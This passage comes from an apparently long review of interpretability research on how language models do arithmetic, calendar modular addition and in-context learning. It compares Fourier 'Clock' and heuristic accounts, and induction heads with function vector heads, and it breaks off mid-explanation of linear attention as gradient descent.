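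Kantamneni and Tegmark admit that they don't know how the model gets from the two separate helices to the helix for the sum. They suspect that it uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation. But this step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Any mechanism that starts with numbers on a helix and produces their sum on another helix would have passed the same tests.

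"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" mentions the Pizza algorithm as a reason for caution and allows that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum fitted noticeably worse, and the paper considers it likely that this model adds in a modified way. It still concludes that all three models use the Clock. Subhash Kantamneni's blog post of the same title calls the match with a one-layer transformer a source of hope that our understanding of small models can scale to larger ones. The toy-model result seems to have filled a gap in the evidence. The measurements show the sum appearing on a helix in the middle layers, but the name "Clock" also implies how the model computed it.

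### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models on all four arithmetic operations, with numbers up to 300. Using activation patching, the researchers found a circuit in Llama-3-8B made up of the MLPs and a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. In each of the 16 middle and late layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer's total) were enough to do so. The high faithfulness shows that they found the components that produce the answer, but it would be just as high if those neurons implemented the Clock.

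They then plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed recognisable patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range, including the correct one, 158. Other neurons raise the score of 158 for other reasons, such as its last digit, and the small increases add up until 158 has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

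They sorted the heuristics into types, including ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of equal numbers. To decide whether a neuron follows a rule that covers, say, 1,000 prompts, they took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active or did most to promote the right answer. They counted the neuron as a match if the rule covered at least 60% of these prompts. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

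That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the team defined the types after looking at the neurons. They also left out remainders for some divisors because no neurons had matched them, and chose the 60% threshold after estimating the errors by hand. For division, one type of rule takes its list of answers from the neuron it is supposed to describe. The team acknowledges that the categories reflect what humans can recognise.

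The ablation experiments are better evidence because they could have contradicted the heuristics explanation. When the team removed all neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other prompts. Removing the neurons that best matched the heuristics applicable to a given prompt also did much more damage than removing equally many neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

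Wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average than right ones, contrary to one of the team's predictions, that the model makes mistakes when too few heuristics apply. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly higher when the model was right. The model's success therefore seems to depend on how strongly the neurons promote the correct answer, and the number of applicable heuristics predicts it poorly.

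### Whether the rival account would pass the same tests

A neuron that belongs to a Fourier algorithm could easily pass the matching test for heuristics. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a cosine wave with period 10 and peaks when the first number ends in 4. The prompts on which it is most active would be exactly the tenth or so whose first number ends in 4, so it would perfectly match the rule "the first number ends in 4". Similarly, a wave with period 100 that peaks midway between 50 and 59 would match the rule "the tens digit is 5".

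The ablation results are also compatible with the Clock. In its final step, different neurons can respond to different angles of the sum and promote the answers at those angles. Removing the neurons that respond most strongly to a particular sum would then reduce accuracy on that sum more than on others, as Nikankin and colleagues found.

Neurons that follow heuristics could also do fairly well on Kantamneni and Tegmark's test. For example, a neuron might follow a simple rule about digits and turn on only for sums ending in 4. Waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 would capture 56% of the variance in its activity. A neuron that responds to a range of sums is harder to describe with short-period waves, but a line and a wave with period 100 can approximate its activity, especially when no sum exceeds 198.

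Another difference is that Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to a neuron's activation function, while Nikankin and colleagues measured the output. In GPT-J, the activation function suppresses negative values, so a smooth wave becomes a series of separate pulses. The same neuron can therefore look like a wave in one study and a heuristic in the other.

So many of the periodic neurons and the heuristic neurons are probably the same neurons described in two ways. One of the example neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and a Fourier feature with period 5 can pick out the same numbers. Rules about ranges resemble what Zhou and colleagues call approximation, and rules about remainders resemble what they call classification. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism. *A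 Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that large models represent numbers on several circles at once.

Some of the disagreement may come from the different prompts. With numbers up to 300, GPT-J got only 23% of additions right and Pythia-6.9B 30%. Nikankin and colleagues analysed only the correct answers, so their evidence about heuristics in these two models comes from a minority of the sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added an instruction to the prompt, which raised accuracy. They also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so it may add them differently too.

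Researchers still disagree about how the neurons work together. If the neurons carry out one algorithm, their outputs should combine in the same way for every pair of numbers and add up to the position of the correct sum on each circle. If they follow independent rules, there is no reason to expect such coordination, and the rules should fail to cover some pairs.

### Later evidence from Llama

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a layer. By layer 14, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a four-digit problem had the form a + b, b + a or a + a. Information about carries became easier to read starting around layer 14, and the sum starting around layer 16. Both were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The individual digits of the sum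 became clear only in much deeper layers, and the correct answer first ranked above the other candidates between layers 23 and 31.

Yan interprets this sequence as evidence of computation rather than memorisation. It is weak evidence about which computation the model uses, because either the Clock or a bag of heuristics could produce the sum by layer 19. A readable carry also doesn't show that the model carries digits as people do. Kantamneni and Tegmark had looked for signs of carrying in GPT-J, whose wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 in 46% of cases. If these errors came from failing to carry, they should have been more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not.

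In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing step by identifying 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The model uses these 28 for plain addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Ablating them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The smaller drop came mainly from errors on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons with long periods.

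The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Without this pair, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Each of the two follows a rule that Nikankin and colleagues could have listed as a heuristic, and each is also part of a Fourier feature.

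When the model adds four hours to 18:00, the outputs of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points towards the position of 22 on that group's circle, although no single neuron finds the sum. We would expect this coordination from an algorithm, and it is evidence against a loose collection of independent rules, at least in this layer of this model. However, the circles may not be the whole mechanism, because the team had to make the Fourier features ten times as strong as normal to change the model's answer by changing the positions on the circles.

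The design of Llama's MLPs suggests how it might combine the two numbers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, after passing one through an activation function. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one of these sums to read the first number and the other to read the second. Multiplying two cosines gives

cos(wa)cos(wb) = ½cos(w(a+b)) + ½cos(w(a−b)).

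Computing the sum requires the first term, while the second depends on the difference between the numbers. The Clock uses a product of sines to cancel the second term, but in the Pizza the difference still affects the strength of the signal.

Measuring whether the length of each group's arrow varies with a − b would therefore help distinguish the two in Llama. In plain addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both sums, so this simple account of multiplication may not apply there. The MLPs of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B don't multiply two sums, so if these models use the Clock, they must combine the angles another way.

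## Months and weekdays: a toy-model prediction that failed in Llama

Some calendar questions require modular addition. Finding the month six months after August, for example, means adding 6 and 8 modulo 12. Small transformers trained on modular addition place numbers on circles, and large language models place months and weekdays on circles too. Someone who knows the toy result would expect a language model to start at August and rotate halfway round the circle of months. Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 into February.

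### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles using sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B, and looked for groups that formed a shape in two or more dimensions. Weekdays and months lay on circles in calendar order in both models.

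The grouping was automatic, but the team inspected about 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by eye. Circles were among the shapes they already knew to look for. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether the models contained few or the team had failed to recognise them.

Earlier work on modular arithmetic also inspired the tasks, which were questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Of the 144 month questions, Llama 3 8B got 143 right, Mistral got 125 and GPT-2 got only 10. GPT-2 still represents the months in a circle, so a model can have that representation without being able to do the arithmetic.

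To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, the team trained a probe to read a weekday's position on the circle from the activation at that weekday's token. They then moved the position to another day's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The method also worked for months, but less well.

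This is good evidence that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but it doesn't show what they do next. A model would pass the test whether it rotated the point or only used the point to identify the month as August and then looked up that month's number.

Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token of the question. After they subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days, the answers in layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle. They wrote that the models may therefore use something like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. They were cautiously inferring the method of computing the answers from the shape of the answers, and the toy networks were the main reason to connect the two.

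### Why models have a circle of months

Language models would probably represent the months in a circle even if they never did any calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to how often words occur near each other, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only from such counts, will then represent each month by sines and cosines of its position in the year. The largest sine-cosine pair forms a circle.

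They found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. In embeddings of moderate size, it remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. We should therefore expect the circle whether or not a model rotates anything, so finding one is little evidence of rotation.

### The switch at layer 18

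Feucht and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that holds a particular piece of information. The method trains these directions on pairs of prompts, so that copying the activations along them from one prompt to the other changes the answer in a specified way.

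If a set of directions holds only the starting month, copying its contents from the prompt "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. The team searched separately for directions that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They searched at the last token in every layer and tested the results on new pairs of prompts.

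Just before the MLP in layer 18, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough to change the starting month as predicted in 93% of tests, and another eight changed the number of months in 98%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while directions for the answer worked in 85% of tests. This suggests the MLP combines the two inputs. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same layer. In plain addition, which has no cycle, the two inputs were harder to separate, but the sum also became available after this MLP.

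The team then trained circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues and found the circle of starting months at the month's own token across successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available after layer 18. If Llama rotated a point around the circle of months, the circle should have been present when the model combined the inputs.

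This null result is weaker than it looks because the probes searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the circle of answers in the top directions only after subtracting the effects of the inputs. The probes might have missed a circle at layer 18 of Llama for the same reason.

### Patching between sums and months

A better test is to swap activations between calendar questions and addition problems. If Llama uses ordinary addition for both, its state after layer 18 should be much the same for "six months after August" as for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into unrelated questions about months, expecting the model to answer "February" regardless of the question. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions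 correctly.

They also patched in the other direction, from months to addition. An addition problem patched with the state from "six months after August" should give 14. The patched model gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The team suggests the extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the copied state may not specify one.

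The two hypotheses make different predictions for 9 and 21. On a circle of twelve, they are the same point, since both mean September. If Llama had rotated around such a circle, its state would have been the same for both, but the patched addition problems gave different numbers for the two.

### Errors after December

Llama's mistakes also fit ordinary addition better than rotation. It got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the count went past December. If Llama were rotating around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January, because both require the same rotation.

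Part of the drop comes from large numbers, since the questions went up to 24 months and adding more than 12 always passes December. But the reported accuracies imply that among questions adding at most 12 months, Llama correctly answered all 66 that stayed within the year but only 52 of the 78 that passed December.

Patching showed that in many of these errors, Llama had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, "twenty months after October" corresponds to 20 + 10 = 30, which converts to June. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into addition problems, Llama output the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

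Anyone could have compared accuracy before and after December without looking inside the model, but the result is less clear in other tests. Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the month questions of Engels and colleagues, who used a different prompt and counted only the highest-scoring month. According to their list of errors, Mistral missed 13 of the 78 questions that pass December and 6 of the other 66. This difference is in the same direction but much smaller, so we cannot infer from it that Mistral also uses ordinary addition.

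### Shared neurons and Fourier probes

Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama shares between plain addition and the calendar tasks because their outputs lay largely within the directions that hold the sum. They chose the threshold for this by eye. With the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for hours were among the 28.

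The table gives Llama's accuracy on questions that add at most one full cycle, when the team ablated either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | Without the layer's other neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

These neurons have periods ranging from 2 to 100, which suit decimal numbers. None has the period of 12, 7 or 24 that we would expect from the calendar tasks.

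The team identified these periods with Fourier probes, which read the sine and cosine of the sum for a given period. They trained the probes only on plain addition, then used them to change Llama's answers about the calendar. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the activation to the positions for 6 on all the relevant circles should change the answer to June. On average over many prompts, such changes worked for months, weekdays and hours. This is strong evidence that the features matter for the calendar tasks, because the probes were not trained on those tasks.

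These probes came out of research on toy models. Kantamneni and Tegmark link the Clock and Pizza algorithms to the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, and their own helix uses four of the same periods. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) had also found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, published a plain-language account called *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, in which the team says it would not have discovered the mechanism without this earlier work.

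So the toy precedent predicted the wrong algorithm but helped researchers find the right features. It was also partly right about the method, since Llama does use modular addition, though not on the calendar's own cycle as predicted. In Goodfire's example, Llama adds 6 and 8 separately on each circle, getting 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10.

Researchers who rely on familiar features can also miss the rest of a mechanism. The Fourier features mostly failed to change the answers to some prompts, such as "three months after January", even at the tenfold strength they needed. This may be because something else in the model contributes in a form that Fourier probes don't detect. Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

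### How far the result extends

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and three cyclic concepts, and only questions that count forwards. They did not work out how Llama converts 14 into February. They also don't know how it numbers the weekdays. Patching into addition suggested that Llama represents Monday as 5, and this numbering predicted the results of patching in the other direction reasonably well. But for the Fourier probes they counted from Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, because this gave the most consistent results. This is post-hoc fitting, so the evidence on weekdays is weaker than the evidence on months. The ablations do show that the same neurons matter for both.

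Two later studies also found that the shape of a representation was a poor guide to how a model uses it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Monday slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size.

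They then moved a weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. Llama represents the time of day, but it doesn't seem to do so in the gaps between weekdays on the circle.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The model's number representations were curved, but moving one along a single straight direction was enough to change the answer. A researcher who started from the helix might have looked for a comparison of angles. The team does not conclude that curved representations are always unused, and cites earlier work on a model that computes with a curved representation of character counts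 to decide where to break a line.

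## Induction heads and in-context learning

In in-context learning, a model improves at a task using examples or earlier text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One proposed mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Researchers worked out induction heads in toy models and then found them in much larger language models, which do not use the rotation around a circle of months. Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning induction heads explain.

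### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a two-layer model, they found heads that work together to complete "A B ... A" with "B". Take the text "Mrs Potter smiled at Mrs", with each word as one token:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The vector at "Potter" now records that "Mrs" came just before.
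2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for a position with "Mrs" recorded as the preceding token, and finds "Potter".
3. The head copies "Potter" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because the vectors at "Potter" and the second "Mrs" have nothing in common at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and has little effect.

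Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, so they follow a general rule rather than a memorised list of word pairs. The team concluded that induction heads can explain in-context learning in these small models, and left larger models for a second paper.

### The claim about large models

The second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), appeared less than three months later. It proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. It included a looser form of induction, in which the earlier text only has to resemble the current text.

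They measured in-context learning using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A model that makes good use of earlier text should have a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, so they used the difference between the two as their score. A difference of 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

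"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. But they improved too when the architecture was changed so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer.

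Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. But the team had no ablations for its full-scale models, and it graded its evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
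| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also described how the correlation could be misleading. The jump might come when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at the same time. The gap stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but the mechanism behind it could have changed. They therefore considered their case stronger for the time of the jump than for the finished model.

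### How later papers restated it

Some later accounts kept part of this caution. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers, but said only that induction heads "appear" to contribute strongly. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), describes the heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning and calls for more ablations.

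Other papers drop the distinction between small and large models. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) calls induction heads a type of circuit in large language models "believed to be critical" for in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the 2022 result by saying that ablating the heads "wipes out most in-context learning". That is true of the small attention-only models, but a reader would think it applies to language models in general.

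These papers also left out how the 2022 study measured in-context learning. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt and applies it to a new case. Olsson and colleagues had said that their definition was different and did not isolate specific behaviours.

### Function vectors

Few-shot tasks often require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", but an induction head has no earlier "Cairo" to copy.

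Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that tell the model which task to do. They started with large models, of 6 to 70 billion parameters, and selected heads by their effect on the answer. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record each head's average output at the last token.
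2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In GPT-J, the team kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

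The vector had much less effect when the team added it in late layers. This suggests that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer itself.

These function vector heads can look like induction heads because they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, but some of them don't show the induction pattern on other repeated text. A researcher who already knew about induction heads could easily have misclassified them from their attention alone.

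### Twelve models compared

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured the share of attention that the head paid, at each repeated token, to the token that had followed it the first time. The function vector score is the average rise in the right answer's probability in Todd and colleagues' test. They classed the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads and the top 2% on the function vector score as function vector heads.

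In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score.

The researchers then ablated 1 to 20% of the heads, in order of score. They tested the models on 19 tasks not used for scoring, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

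This damage might have come from heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads, so they repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still substantially reduced accuracy.

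The exclusion rule is a good but imperfect control, because a function vector head at the 95th percentile for induction still counts as having a low induction score. For heads that score high on both measures, the experiment can't show which function matters.

The comparison also favours function vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Using new tasks for the ablations prevents the researchers from choosing heads that matter only for particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. It is unsurprising that heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers matter for few-shot accuracy. The more informative result is that ablating most of the heads chosen for their resemblance to the toy mechanism did not reduce accuracy much.

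### Why the two studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results differ from earlier ones, and consider the choice of measure the most important. They call the 2022 measure token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads under the exclusion rule affected token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, while ablating function vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

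Repetition in ordinary text explains much of this. A long document repeats names and phrases, so a model that can copy them predicts the 500th token better than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues saw this in the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the jump, their models were better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

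The second reason is that the two kinds of head are correlated. Earlier ablations of induction heads also removed some function vector heads, and researchers attributed all the damage to the loss of induction heads.

The effect of removing heads also depends on scale. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one kind of head affected few-shot accuracy about as much as removing the other, and the difference grew with model size. Someone who studied only small models would have had little reason to suspect that induction heads would matter less in larger ones.

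### The case for induction heads

The token-loss results support part of the original claim, since induction heads seem to matter for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The support is limited, though, because the advantage of induction heads over function vector heads shrank as the models grew, and neither ablation had a clear effect in the smallest models. The second result is odd because small models had provided the strongest evidence in 2022.

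Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also found that ablating induction heads had large effects on few-shot accuracy. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Ablating the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy with ten examples from 91.3% to 51.5%, close to chance. Ablating random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 79.7%.

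Another experiment left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy fell to 58.7%, so most of the damage from ablating the heads came from losing this attention pattern. This evidence is more specific than an ablation, but it does not rule out function vectors, because function vector heads also attend to the answers in the examples and blocking that attention could disable them too.

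The tasks also differ in that a model can answer "Foo" or "Bar" by copying from the prompt, which it can't do with "Cairo". Copying also seems to matter in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before.

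Induction heads might also matter because function vector heads develop from them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction may help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training.

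### Changing how much a model learns to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the text. In "Mrs Potter smiled at Mrs Potter", for example, they would ignore the loss on the second "Potter". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

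After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model with ordinary training. A third model, for which the team ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%. The first model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the team ignored, not how many. At most one of the first model's 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

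The model with little copying still learned few-shot tasks that require new answers, averaging 19.5% accuracy across 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When the team prevented this, the model with little copying did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. On three tasks with whole sentences, this change reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.2% to 4.7%, so even few-shot accuracy can partly measure copying.

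Function vector heads also developed in this model and mattered for its few-shot answers. This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to go through the sudden formation of induction heads first. Induction may still play a smaller role, because a little of it remained. With accuracies of about 20%, it's also unclear whether more capable models would develop the same way.

The experiment also supports the distinction between the two measures. Token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but got worse in the model with little copying. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that a model could not have predicted by copying, the jump disappeared and the two models did about equally well.

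Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training data. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection.

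Yet ablating that model's top induction heads lowered its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from the ablation. The comparison is also noisy, since removing random heads raised the score by 17% in their smallest model.

### Matching by meaning

The looser form of induction has more recent support. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use examples in a prompt to label a new sentence. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new complaint.

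Gao and Gao found that heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the vector at the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. The toy model uses the same two steps, but its heads match on the preceding token instead of the sentence's class. Gao and Gao describe the upper-layer heads as induction heads keyed on a class. They found no step resembling gradient descent, which other toy-model research had proposed as the mechanism of in-context learning.

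In Qwen3-4B, ablating 20 of these heads reduced the correct label's lead by 0.74 nats on average, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. None of these heads alone accounted for more than 0.09 nats. The models use about 90 such heads for the task, whereas a two-layer model can copy with a handful.

The toy model's basic design seems to carry over to this task, as Olsson and colleagues suspected. The evidence covers only tasks with two possible labels, both of which appear in the prompt, so it does not extend to answers such as "Cairo".

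The standard test for induction heads was also a poor guide to the heads that matter. It uses repeated random tokens, which have no meaning to match, and is available in a common software library. When Gao and Gao ablated the 16 heads that scored highest on such a test in Llama-3.2-3B, the correct label's lead grew by about a nat. These heads had been keeping the label-copying heads' attention on the start of the prompt. A team that used the test to find the source of this model's few-shot ability would have chosen heads that weakened it.

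## In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on some examples. In 2022, two teams showed that small transformers trained on regression problems can behave as if they ran a learning algorithm of this kind on the examples in their prompt, although their weights stay fixed. Other researchers soon proposed that large language models learn from prompts in the same way. This mechanism would differ from induction heads, which copy earlier text, and from function vector heads, which encode the task.

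### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced the toy set-up in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained transformers on prompts that contain only numbers. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen linear function, followed by a new input whose output the network must predict. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

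Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to set the weights of a single attention layer so that it does this with one step of gradient descent. In the simplest case, the prediction for an input x is wx, with a single weight w. To reduce the squared error on N examples, gradient descent changes w by

(η/N) × the sum of (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ over the examples,

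where η is the step size. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), w starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The new weight is 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4)/2 = 0.5, so the prediction at 3 is 1.5. The right answer is 6, so one small step goes only part of the way.

An attention layer can get the same 1.5 without computing w. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each other position, and adds up the values at those positions according to how well the keys match. Von Oswald's team removed the softmax, the function that normally turns the matches into shares that add up to one. In the resulting linear attention, each position contributes its value times the product of key and query. If the inputs serve as keys and query, and the outputs as values, the layer works as follows:

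1. The query 3 times the keys 1 and 2 gives 3 and 6.
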